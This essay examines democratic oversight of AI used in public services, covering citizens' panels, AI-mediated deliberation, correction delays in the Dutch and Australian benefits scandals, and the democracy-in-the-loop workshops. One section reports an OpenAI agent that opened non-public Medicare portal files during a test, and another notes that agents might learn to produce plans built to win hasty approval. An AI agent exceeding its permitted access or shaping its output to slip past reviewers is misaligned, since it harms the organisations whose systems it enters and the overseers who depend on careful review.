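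The levels don't correspond exactly to the contrast between static and dynamic intervention. A panel at L3 could bind the council to a ratio of 4 for ten years with no way to reopen the decision, which would be a powerful but static intervention. Ovadya and colleagues mention that a binding decision can expire, for example after two years. At L4, going back to the public no longer depends on the council's goodwill, and at L5 residents can revise the terms of their own involvement, which is what dynamic intervention requires.

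A high level also does not guarantee quality. Meta's Oversight Board regularly makes binding decisions about individual disputed posts on the company's platforms, so Ovadya and colleagues put that work at L4. But Meta did not design the board to represent the public. The researchers warn that moving up the scale with a poor process can commit an organisation to a bad decision, and they list thirteen dimensions for judging whether a process deserves more power.

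Six of these concern the process. Members should represent the population, have the information they need, and deliberate rather than react. Their decision should have substance, the process should withstand manipulation, and outsiders should be able to follow it. Three more concern the council, which has to build the panel into its work, commit to the outcome and be able to bind itself. A council that promises L3 while its contract lets only the supplier change the threshold fails the last of these three. The remaining four concern the wider public, who must know about the panel, be willing to take part, accept its legitimacy and have watchdogs that hold the council to its commitments.

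Ovadya and colleagues do not settle which decisions belong at which level. They see a stronger case for sharing power when a decision affects third parties, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort. The benefits tool seems to meet all three conditions, since a refused applicant has no other council to turn to.

### Panels on AI so far

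AI companies and governments have run several exercises with the public, but mostly at the bottom of the scale. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative but can only inform the company's policies and product decisions, so Ovadya and colleagues rate them L1. They tentatively give the same rating to Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans supplied principles for a chatbot. Anthropic did use one of the public's clauses to train a model that it later released. If it had settled in advance how it would accept, reword or reject the public's principles, the exercise could have counted as L2.

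More recently, the European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience brought together about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states for three sessions over three months, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. They discussed AI alongside social media, political transparency, crisis preparedness and several other subjects, and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. The Commission says these will inform its work, which puts the panel at L1. It is too early to say what the Commission will adopt. Because the panel covered so many subjects in so few sessions, it also had far less time for AI than the benefits panel would need for a single number.

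None of these exercises is known to have completed a second round, in which citizens see the effects of their rule and revise it. A trial in the London borough of Camden has come closer, though it concerns adult social care rather than AI. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes how more than 1,200 residents answered an opening question, after which 41 of them, drawn by lot, met online three times. Demos then took their ideas back to the wider public and planned to return to the 41 for final conclusions. That last step comes before the council decides anything, so the residents will refine their proposals without having seen them in practice.

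The evidence is better on how panels affect their members. Theuwis and colleagues (2025) combined 100 quantitative studies from 1980 to 2020, many of them about mini-publics. Taking part changed people's views on policy, improved their knowledge, reasoning and attitudes to politics, and made them more confident that they could understand politics and take part in it. *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, a review of what happens after members go home, leaves it much less certain how far these effects last or reach people who were never on a panel. Members can also learn a great deal even when the council ignores their panel's recommendations.

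### Would organised groups do better?

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute questions the whole approach, arguing that research on AI and democracy has fixated on choosing citizens by lot and having them reason together, as if they could set aside their interests. Most people enter politics through groups and causes, and work out what they want by acting with others. Democracy also depends on repeated bargaining. A faction that loses a vote accepts the result because it expects to bargain again and perhaps win next time. A panel that dissolves after six weekends can't make or keep such bargains.

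The essay's alternative is enduring publics, groups that form around a shared problem and stay together. One example is ISAIAH, a multi-faith organisation in Minnesota that brings together churches, Islamic centres, childcare providers and others with different interests. It belonged to a coalition that helped pass a large package of social legislation in 2023, when the majority in the state senate was a single seat.

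In the other example, where the stakes were far higher than with the benefits tool, American officials needed a new formula for deciding who receives a donated kidney. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donor families fought for and won a say, and the groups eventually reached a compromise that most of them could accept. The essay, which draws on a book by David Robinson, says this took a decade, while *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) says it took 20 years. The public helped to rewrite an algorithm that makes decisions about people, which none of the AI panels described above did. Rather than being drawn by lot, these participants took part because they or their relatives needed a kidney.

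This criticism also applies to the French convention. A trade union can campaign at the next election against a government that weakens a promise to it, but the convention's 150 members have much less leverage once they have gone back to their jobs.

But relying on organised groups can leave out people affected by the benefits office's rules. Kidney patients share hospitals and doctors, whereas a cleaner with two jobs may never meet another person whom the income rule has caught. Choosing panel members by lot gives such people a seat whether or not anyone has organised them. The essay acknowledges that it exaggerates the contrast and that occasional deliberation can supplement political competition. A council could use both by giving claimants' groups and taxpayers' associations the right to put evidence before the panel and, with enough signatures, to make it meet again. These groups could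 also still protest if the council ignored the result.

### Expertise, capture and weak mandates

Another objection is that ordinary people don't understand AI. Ter-Minassian presents an argument from Klein's *Le goût du vrai* that science settles questions by evidence rather than agreement, and must give expert knowledge more weight than public opinion. This is right about some of the questions a panel might face. Fifty residents cannot settle by a vote whether the tool's probabilities are accurate. The cost ratio, though, is a question of values. Ter-Minassian similarly replies that many decisions about AI concern effects on society that anyone can understand after learning the core technical ideas. Questions that mix facts and values are harder. A panel that asks for "no bias" needs an expert to explain that there are several incompatible ways to measure bias, and the expert's choice of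 examples may well decide which one the panel picks.

Critics worry more that the organiser will capture the panel than that its members will know too little, and they have better reason to. At L1, the council decides when to call a panel, what to ask it and what its answer means. A director who wants to keep the tool could ask residents how the refusal letters should look. The panel might answer that question well, and the council could then advertise the tool as publicly approved. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argues that a citizens' assembly on AI should be independent of both governments and leading AI companies. Residents' beliefs about who is in charge also matter. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government and industry to set limits on AI.

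The panel's independence makes it harder to answer the opposite complaint, that nobody elected it. Residents can vote out a council whose threshold they dislike, but they can't vote out 50 people drawn by lot. For this reason, L2 seems the best fit for a city council. The panel's threshold takes effect by default, and elected councillors can overrule it only in public and on grounds they fixed beforehand, so voters would know whom to blame. A council that often used its veto would in effect be back at L1, so it should publish how often it does so.

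### What a standing panel would need

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) outlines a permanent citizens' panel for the United States. A hundred people drawn by lot would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose three constitutions for AI models, and certain federal contracts would be open only to companies that trained their models on one of the three. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would test models trained on each constitution and could call the panel back if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate. Later panels could keep, amend or replace their predecessors' choices.

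This proposal contains most of the cycle, including measurement and a return to a citizens' panel. Its weak point is that members have little control over the agenda. They could not draft a constitution, only select one from a pool supplied by AI companies, research organisations and petitions with at least 100,000 signatures. The same federal body would brief the panel, analyse the candidate constitutions and decide when to recall the panel between terms. Members who disliked all the candidates would have to wait for the next panel.

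A city would need something similar on a smaller scale, starting with a local law that specifies the panel's remit, who can require it to meet, the council's deadline for replying and the grounds for a veto. The council may lack the authority to hand over some powers, and the panel could not authorise refusals that national law forbids.

The contract with the supplier matters just as much. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes how public bodies with few technical staff write loose specifications for AI discussion tools, then waive or rarely use their rights to audit the software. The same problem would affect the benefits tool. The council would need a contract that obliges the supplier to change the threshold on request and hand over the data for the yearly check. Without these terms, it might have to wait for the next tender.

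If the panel meets for six days in its first year, it would cost the council about €200,000, or €20 for each refusal the tool currently proposes. Fifty members at €150 a day would cost €45,000, and seven facilitators at €600 a day about €25,000. Re-examining 400 files at two hours each would take roughly half a post, or €30,000. A full-time organiser would cost €60,000, and recruitment, rooms, interpreters and childcare perhaps €40,000. These figures are guesses, and a first attempt could cost more. Demos' trial, which covers two councils and includes developing the method, has a budget of €1 million.

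A small town with 300 applications a year could not justify its own panel. It might share one with its neighbours, if they all use the same tool, or settle for a good appeals process and an outside audit.

### Using AI to find common ground

Fifty people can't speak for everyone, and 5,000 are too many for an ordinary discussion. AI might help a group that large deliberate, though it would not give them any more authority over the benefits tool. The best-known evidence comes from *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues. They built an AI system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

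Participants were placed in groups, usually of five, but never spoke to one another. Each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many group statements. A second model predicted how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule combined these predictions to choose which drafts to show the group. Participants ranked those drafts themselves, criticised the winner in writing, and then ranked a revised set.

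Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. In this comparison, neither they nor the machine saw any criticism before writing their statements. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length.

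People's own views also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one group in five moving from a three–two split to a four–one split. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In other groups, whose members only read and rated one another's opinions, agreement did not change. Human mediators seemed to produce a similar shift when their statement won, so the cause may be mediation rather than anything specific to AI.

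Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average. The machine's first statements gave their opinions a matching weight of 29%, and the revised statements gave them a larger weight of 36%. Even so, the majority grew more often than the minority did.

The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, socio-economic status and region. It met for an hour a week for three weeks. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. But the assembly heard no experts and had no fact-finding phase, which a panel on the cost ratio would need most.

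In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that people who interact only with a machine are not deliberating. He thinks trust and empathy grow out of the friction that the system removes, and points out that the study did not measure whether participants came to respect one another. Participants might also examine a statement less critically because they think a machine is neutral. He fears a "consensus machine" that finds acceptable wording but leaves the underlying disagreement unchanged.

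*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related criticism by Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not want discussion to aim at consensus. The original paper anticipates some of this by saying that a group statement can describe a range of opinions instead of a single view. It also acknowledges that private mediation loses body language and the chance to form relationships. Sætra's point about respect remains unanswered, although a future experiment could easily test it.

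No independent team appears to have replicated the experiments. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues mostly discuss the original results and what it would take to use such a system for real decisions. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which telling people that AI would be involved made some groups less willing to join a deliberation.

A tool like this could help the benefits panel's members write down the reasons on which they agree, but it should not set the ratio. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the system, at least when it picks the drafts, infers what participants would prefer instead of asking them. The panel has only 50 people and one number to choose, so the council can ask them directly.

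It would be cheaper to simulate the panel with AI agents. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested something close to this. He gave groups of AI agents the initial answers of real people who had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle about how to test a rule, and compared the outcomes for 100 groups. In the two fairest comparisons, the agents' rate of full consensus was 34 to 44 percentage points higher than the people's. About a fifth of the people never posted, while the agents almost always did, but the gap hardly changed when Shao adjusted for participation. Agreement among the agents also didn't indicate that they had found the right answer. The cost ratio has no right answer, so the gap might be larger or smaller when a panel decides it, and a council would have to convene the real panel to find out.

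## How long correction takes

Some forms of human oversight correct mistakes faster than others. A caseworker can override a proposed refusal in seconds, an appeal usually takes months, and changing a law can take years. A citizens' panel that meets once a year cannot help an applicant whose rent is due on Friday. The slower forms tend to affect more decisions, but the system keeps making the same mistakes until somebody changes it.

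### What each month costs

A simple formula gives the harm done before a correction takes effect:

harm = wrong decisions per month × (months to detect + months to decide + months to change)

In the benefits example, 2,280 wrong refusals a year remain after the caseworker's review and the appeals, or 190 a month. Suppose the council needs six months to notice the problem, four to decide what to do and two to get the supplier to change the tool. Over those 12 months, 2,280 wrong refusals go uncorrected. If the council suspends refusals as soon as it detects the problem, the total is 6 × 190 = 1,140.

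Once the council is willing to suspend, only the detection time matters, and that may be the easiest part to shorten. The office issues about 770 refusals a month. Re-examining a random 50 of them would take about 100 hours a month and find about 13 that were wrong, while a council that believed its error rate was 5% would expect two or three. Detecting the problem after one month instead of six would spare another 950 people.

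However, suspending a refusal does not by itself give the applicant any money. During the six months it takes to decide on a change and make it, the office would hold about 4,630 refusals, of which 1,200 would have been wrong. If it pays all these applicants provisionally, it also pays 3,430 people who are not entitled. If it pays none of them, the 1,200 are no better off, and they have no decision to appeal against. The figure of 1,140 therefore assumes provisional payments.

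### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch state paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and expected them to cover part of the cost. If a parent left some of that contribution unpaid, or a signature was missing, the tax authority reclaimed the allowance for the whole year. Officials called this the "all or nothing" approach.

The authority also used a self-learning model to select suspicious applications for manual checks. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory. But the rule that turned a small mistake into a large debt came from officials, not the model, and a reviewer who checked every flagged file carefully could still have applied it.

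The dates below come from *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry that heard ministers and senior officials under oath.

| Date | Who could have intervened | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | Cabinet and parliament | Passed the benefits law without the hardship clause that the Council of State had recommended |
| 2009 | Tax authority | Chose to reclaim everything, although the state's lawyer had advised assessing each case |
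| 2011–12 | Council of State, also the highest administrative court | Upheld full repayment |
| 2014–15 | Ministers and officials at two ministries | Considered reclaiming only the unpaid contribution, then let the idea drop |
| March 2017 | Managers of the benefits department | Did not follow an internal memo that advised compensating parents |
| August 2017 | National Ombudsman | Criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation |
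| August 2019 | State secretary Menno Snel | Let forced recovery continue in similar cases |
| October 2019 | Council of State | Abandoned its earlier case law |
| November 2019 | Parliament | Pressed Snel into suspending recovery |
| December 2019 | Cabinet | Introduced proportionate repayments |

Nearly 27 months passed between the Ombudsman's report and the suspension. In the meantime, the authority kept labelling parents "malicious" or "grossly negligent", which denied them a repayment plan they could afford. It gave 25,000 to 35,000 people this label between 2012 and 2019, and in a later sample, 94% of the labels were unjustified by present-day criteria. That averages roughly 245 to 340 unjustified labels a month over the eight years. The actual monthly number must have varied, since the authority raised the debt threshold for these investigations from €1,500 to €10,000 in 2016.

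Many people had noticed the problem, so slow detection explains only part of the delay. One ministry made childcare policy and another ran the payments, so each minister could say the other was responsible. Ministers usually received warnings as news about one childcare agency, and they did not ask how many other parents were in the same position. Officials also presented these cases as fraud, which made the parents' complaints easier to discount. When a minister left, the warnings did not reach the successor.

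Information also got stuck inside the tax authority. Two former state secretaries described a "layer of loam" between themselves and their officials. The 2017 memo had called the department's conduct reprehensible, but the department's managers discussed how to proceed and not the memo's contents. In September 2017, a month after the Ombudsman's report, the government told parliament that there was no evidence of unnecessary harm to parents, an answer the minister responsible later called idiotic. Parliament did not receive the complete memo until December 2020.

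Appeals did not serve as a warning because the court agreed with the tax authority. The authority had asked judges to confirm its strict reading of the law, and then treated their approval as proof that it had no other choice. Each appeal that a parent lost made the policy look sounder. Snel finally acted because of outside pressure from journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and from members of parliament.

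Parliament contributed to the problem as well as to its correction. The 2020 inquiry was set up to examine mainly ministers and top officials. A later inquiry, described in the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blamed all three branches of government, including MPs who had pushed for a tough line on fraud and passed badly designed laws. The inquiry also found that the underlying patterns persisted.

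Repairing the damage has taken longer than changing the rule. By February 2026, the government had recognised more than 43,000 of about 69,000 applicants as victims, and about 7,400 parents were contesting their assessments, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). Every recognised parent receives at least €30,000. Welingelichte Kringen's *Alle aanmeldingen gedupeerden toeslagenschandaal beoordeeld* puts the budget for redress at €11.7 billion.

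Parents who lost a home or a job can claim additional compensation, but about 9,000 of them were waiting for a committee that would have needed another 15 years to reach them all. The government asked them to switch to faster routes, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). One of those routes has since developed its own queue. *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Moinat, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions, cites a newspaper report that parents wait 180 days before anyone starts on their claim.

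### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was automated but did not use AI. From 2015, the government compared the income welfare recipients had reported every fortnight with their annual tax records. Where the two differed, it often assumed people had earned the same amount each fortnight and demanded money back. Anyone with irregular work, like the cleaner in the benefits example, could appear to owe money when they did not.

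The 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this averaging had no proper legal basis. In March 2017 a tribunal member ruled against a debt calculated this way. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily use the ruling. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court.

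The highest court in the Netherlands upheld a bad rule for years. An Australian tribunal rejected one early, but its ruling was binding only in that case, so the department could ignore it in others. A duty to publish such rulings and answer them within a fixed time would have addressed the Australian problem but not the Dutch one.

### When an agent acts in many small steps

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, using software such as databases and email, without a person specifying each step. They can raise the number of wrong decisions per month and make each one harder to catch. If an agent cleared three months of benefit applications over a weekend and sent the letters itself, then at the tool's usual error rate, 750 wrong refusals would go out before a caseworker came back on Monday.

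One response is to make the agent ask for permission as it works. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who face a stream of approval requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. If the benefits agent asked permission for 40 small actions per refusal, 10,000 refusals a year would produce 400,000 requests. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would take about 1,100 hours, or two-thirds of a full-time post. At a minute each, the work would fill four posts.

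The requests can also be hard to judge one by one. An agent might ask to open a tax record, compare two figures, and then update a file. Each step could look harmless even though the wages in the record are out of date. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. People who only watch also lose track of the situation, so they are badly prepared when they have to step in.

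Agents may also remove other chances to intervene. In an ordinary office, one employee might check the income, another write the letter and a third update the housing records. Any of them could ask why the cleaner's wages had suddenly dropped. If one agent does all three jobs in a single run, those handovers disappear. This is an inference about how offices would use agents, and a council could preserve the chances to intervene by making the agent stop between steps.

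Two of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues collect suit this case well. The office could let the agent read records freely but require approval before it sends a refusal, so the caseworker sees the whole file once instead of 40 fragments. It could also keep testing caseworkers by planting known errors in the agent's work, which would reveal a weakness within weeks, long before appeals could. But these tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could misuse them to rate staff.

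The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues reports no new experiments, and much of its evidence on agents comes from software developers. The paper supports the worry about approval fatigue better than it supports any particular estimate of how many errors a benefits office would miss. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, hasty approvals may teach the agents to produce plans that are easy to approve without careful review.

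### An incident that took 83 days to report

A government can't respond to an incident that only a company knows about. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in eastern Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in an internal test opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government considered the impact relatively minor. The files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

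Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The message went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

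By Australian dates, 88 days passed between the access and the shutdown. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident and at least 29 more to tell the agency, which then took five days to respond. OpenAI attributed the gap after August to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would also have wasted the agency's time. But the agency confirmed the weakness within five days of the email, including a weekend, so an earlier and less complete warning would probably have been more useful.

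### Ways to buy time

Suspending a decision during an appeal protects people who already receive money. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. Justice Black warned in dissent that governments would respond by investigating new applicants exhaustively before paying them anything. If he was right, some of the burden of protecting existing recipients falls on people still waiting for their first payment.

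A first-time applicant like the cleaner would need a provisional payment instead. In the appeals example, 309 people appeal and only 69 of them are not entitled. If the council paid each appellant €1,000 during the appeal and recovered none of the wrong payments, those payments would cost it €69,000. Provisional payments would attract more appeals, though. If a tenth of the correctly refused applicants appealed, the cost would rise to about €686,000.

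Introducing a system in stages limits how many people an undetected fault can affect. Britain introduced Universal Credit, which merged six benefits, from 2013 through legal orders that applied to particular areas and types of claimant. If the benefits council used its tool on only a tenth of applications at first, six months of undetected errors would result in 114 wrong refusals instead of 1,140. But if the tool also speeds up payments, the other nine-tenths of applicants have to wait for faster payments, possibly for a long time. British ministers planned to finish moving people to Universal Credit in 2017 and were still moving them in 2024.

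An expiry date forces somebody to decide whether a rule should continue. The temporary powers in the UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 mostly lapsed after two years, and the House of Commons also voted on them every six months. MPs renewed them each time, so a vote does not guarantee much scrutiny. The Dutch parliament could have amended its benefits law in any year from 2005. A two-year expiry date would have required seven votes by the end of 2019, but Dutch MPs might well have renewed the law readily in 2013, after a widely reported fraud. Expiry can also delay decisions if the benefits tool's mandate lapses and the council has to recruit staff to decide cases by hand.

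Reporting deadlines shorten the time between discovery and notification. The GDPR gives organisations 72 hours to tell the authority about most personal data breaches, and the AI Act sets a general limit of 15 days for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Neither rule applied to the Medicare portal. A 15-day limit counted from 12 August would have brought the warning forward by two weeks, to 27 August, but it would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the problem. Deadlines do little harm to applicants unless an authority responds to an early, mistaken report by freezing a system that pays them.

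The power to halt a system matters most when problems are detected quickly but decisions are slow. Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection authorities temporarily or permanently ban the processing of personal data. Regulators do stop public systems, as when the Belgian authority ordered the suspension of Dilbeek's permit-zone system.

People with the power to intervene may still delay, as Snel did in August 2019. His officials told him that 4,527 parents in the similar cases had outstanding debts. They advised against suspending recovery for all of them because it might look like an admission that more had gone wrong, set a precedent, cost tax revenue and create a lot of work. They also could not yet tell which parents the authority had treated unlawfully. The House of Representatives' inquiry quotes Snel as saying he could have pressed "the pause button for everybody". He did so ten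 weeks after his August decision, after MPs demanded it.

A minister or director who has to admit a mistake to stop it has a reason to wait for more information. A council could instead let an auditor order a halt, or require an automatic one when a monthly sample finds more than, say, 20% of refusals wrong. It would also have to decide in advance what happens to applicants during the halt. Dutch politicians had learned how visible late payments are. One of Snel's predecessors, Frans Weekers, resigned in early 2014 after a new rule about bank accounts had delayed many people's benefits. The all-or-nothing approach, which harmed fewer people but far more severely, continued for almost six more years.

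## Democracy-in-the-loop and its test in four workshops

Appeals, friction and citizens' panels usually operate separately. Ohren and colleagues combine them in democracy-in-the-loop, a process with repeated rounds. In autumn 2024, they tested a first version with about 70 people in four European cities.

### A mini-public in place of one controller

Ohren and colleagues object that human-in-the-loop oversight makes one operator stand for everyone. They also argue that it tends to limit this operator to keeping the process efficient and preventing catastrophic errors. A caseworker could do both well without ever asking why the benefits tool treats flatmates who share bills as couples. Ohren and colleagues also object that society-in-the-loop gathers input without sustaining a discussion, though this describes the practice better than it describes Rahwan's own text.

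In their diagram of human-in-the-loop oversight, a single controller oversees and updates the system. Society-in-the-loop keeps that controller and adds a social contract among groups with conflicting interests. Democracy-in-the-loop keeps the contract but replaces the controller with a mini-public, and adds feedback loops that let its members keep changing the system.

A round at the benefits office might begin before a new version of the tool goes live. The panel reads 20 anonymised files and writes down its own decisions before seeing the tool's proposals. Through this friction, the panel finds that the tool refuses flatmates whom most members would have paid. A claimants' group contests the rule and brings evidence from appeals. The panel deliberates and has the rule removed. Six months later, it reviews similar files and finds that some couples now claim to be flatmates, so it has to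 decide whether that matters more than the wrong refusals prevented by removing the rule.

Ohren and colleagues want the process to accommodate several viewpoints and leave room for dissent. If panel members still disagreed about flatmates, they could have the tool pass those files to a caseworker without proposing an answer.

But a mini-public cannot replace the caseworker. If all 50 members spent ten minutes on each of the 10,000 proposed refusals, the work would take about 83,000 hours a year, a full-time job for every member. Ohren and colleagues write of "real-time" oversight, but a panel could exercise that only over a discussion tool it is using itself. For a tool that proposes 40 refusals every working day, the panel could control the rules while caseworkers continued to check the files.

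The framework also does not specify whether a public body must obey the panel, which is what the Democracy Levels measure, or how often the panel meets. The diagram of democracy-in-the-loop labels the AI system's function as "uncontested", which is odd for a model built around contestation, though the label may be left over from the older diagrams. Residents who think the council should not automate refusals at all would want to contest that function.

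### What happened in the four cities

The workshops, called the Digital Democracy Lab, were part of Knowledge Technologies for Democracy (KT4D), an EU-funded project. Trinity College Dublin led the project, according to Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank that took part. The Democratic Society, where Ohren and Calderón Lüning work, designed the sessions with a technical team from Hybridcore.

| City | Date in 2024 | Scheduled time | Participants | How partners recruited them |
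|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels | 15 October | 2.5 hours | About 30, half from policymaking bodies and 40% from civil society organisations | Invitations to organisations |
| Kraków | 25 October | 5 hours | 16 economics students | University channels |
| Madrid | 29 October | 5 hours | 12 people aged 18 to 70 with backgrounds in community education and lifelong learning | A partner NGO |
| Dublin | 13 November | 2.5 hours | 12 people from technology and design | An open call at a digital innovation festival |

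All four groups discussed how the EU could make the labour market's transition to AI a just one. The facilitators adapted each session to its audience, according to *Human-Centered AI for Democracy* (Mariani, Sacco and colleagues, 2026), a chapter on four EU projects. The Brussels session focused on policy, those in Kraków and Madrid on citizens' participation, and the Dublin session covered the software in more depth.

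Participants worked with a chatbot called the Demonstrator, which ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model since surpassed by much stronger ones. The chatbot used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and gives them to the model along with the question.

Early in the session, each participant took a 30-question quiz about technology, society and economics. The software then assigned them one of eight personas. Some personas reflected an attitude to technology, from enthusiasm to scepticism, and others reflected a cause, such as defending markets or workers.

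The personas influenced how the chatbot framed its answers, although Ohren and colleagues do not explain how one answer for the whole room accounted for several personas. Online services usually profile people without showing them the result, but the team made the profiles visible so that participants would think about what such categories do.

Many participants disliked the personas because they found them polarising and too simple, and some feared that they would create echo chambers. Others suggested building future tools around shared values. The team had originally expected to use participants' real online data but, as Mariani and colleagues explain, decided that the ethical risks were too high and that people might be reluctant to take part. Participants could answer the quiz truthfully or make up a character, and the team deleted the answers at the end.

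The chatbot drew on ten academic papers, ten policy documents and ten newspaper articles. Participants could see the whole list and select from it, which led them to discuss whose knowledge was missing. Those in Kraków were dismissive of any source from a government agency, while those in Madrid were hesitant about news media. Ohren and colleagues later describe the Madrid reaction more narrowly, as some participants' discomfort with specific news sources.

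This could reflect a difference between Poland and Spain, but one group also consisted of economics students and the other of adults of all ages with experience in community education. With groups of 16 and 12, a few outspoken participants could also have shaped the discussion. The finding still matters for panels on the benefits tool, because a list of documents that seems balanced to the organisers may look biased to members. The Kraków group later debated whether new democratic institutions should guide decisions about training data.

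Participants could chat with the system only as a group. They had to agree on one question, which a facilitator typed in, and the answer appeared on a shared screen. In several sessions, this process led the group to discuss the questions underlying the topic before making policy recommendations. Participants also noticed the assumptions behind different wordings of a question.

Requiring one prompt from the group makes it difficult to represent several perspectives, a problem that Ohren and colleagues mention only briefly. If eleven people want to ask about retraining and one wants to ask about cleaners with two jobs, the group will probably ask about retraining. A facilitator could reserve every third prompt for a question that most of the group did not choose.

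The chatbot answered with a one-page policy paper in a flat, bureaucratic tone. The team chose this style hoping that people would criticise the text instead of accepting it. Participants questioned omissions, debated how much weight the papers gave to different sources, and pointed out contradictions and oversimplifications. They then made several attempts to improve the results.

In Madrid and Kraków, people wanted answers about problems in their own cities, but the chatbot could not provide them. This was partly because it had only 30 source documents, so a newer model with the same documents might not do much better. A benefits panel would have a similar problem if its evidence came only from national statistics.

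### What the workshops can show

The workshops show that a session of this kind is feasible. Policymakers, students and members of the public examined how a chatbot profiled them, what it read and what it wrote, and their criticisms were specific enough for a developer to act on. Ohren and colleagues found that the frictions sometimes made discussion slower or more complex, and that the process relied heavily on facilitators who could question the technology as well as the policy. An organisation that adopted the software would also need to pay for such facilitators, who are harder to supply than the software.

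It is much less certain that the frictions caused the critical discussion. The data consist of the team's field notes and an hour-long debrief with the facilitators after each workshop. The paper reports no comparison group and no before-and-after measurements. The project team also designed, ran and evaluated the sessions itself, so even careful observers may have been biased toward the results they hoped for.

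The participants may also have arrived with critical views. ADAPT Centre's *KT4D's Digital Democracy Lab* (2024), the invitation to the Dublin session, asked readers whether they thought they could "datafy democratic processes" and offered them access to the system's back end. It probably attracted people who enjoy taking software apart.

Ohren and colleagues argue that the participants' scepticism did not simply reflect public opinion, because other research in the project had found that citizens often trust AI too much, especially when it sounds like an expert. But that research involved different people in a different setting, so the contrast could come from the frictions, the facilitators, the choice of participants or everyone knowing that the event was about scrutinising AI.

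The team also interpreted almost every reaction as support for friction. It wrote flat policy papers to provoke criticism, and people criticised them. It made explainer videos to clarify the system, and when people found them simplistic, it counted this as useful friction too. It called some software faults "productive failures". If participants had praised the videos, the team could presumably have said that the videos made the system transparent. A better study would specify beforehand which reactions would count against the idea.

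Even with perfect measurements, the workshops could not have tested the framework's central claim, that a mini-public can control an AI system. Ohren and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the Lab within a mini-public as researchers define it, or as part of any formal decision-making. The chatbot informed a discussion but made no decisions about anyone. No participant risked losing rent money because of a bad answer, and no authority had to choose between following the group and facing the consequences.

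The workshops also mostly lacked the repeated rounds. Participants could change the sources and the prompt during a session, but Ohren and colleagues do not report that the developers revised the personas after people objected to them, or that any group returned to judge a revised system. The workshops therefore tested how people question and discuss an AI tool more than whether their conclusions lead developers to change it.

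### Limits on what participants could change

Ohren and colleagues want participants to "continuously calibrate the technology", but they write that the overall design, including the placement of friction, "cannot be fully open for participant modification". They acknowledge the danger in this, because frictions are never neutral and whoever defines them holds power. Their answer is to make the design choices visible and, when possible, adjustable.

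A practical reason for the limit is that someone has to build a working system before a group can discuss it, and a panel that kept redesigning the software would never get to the benefits. But being able to see how the system works gives residents little power on its own. If they can see that an override takes a three-page form while a refusal takes one click, they still need someone with the authority to change that.

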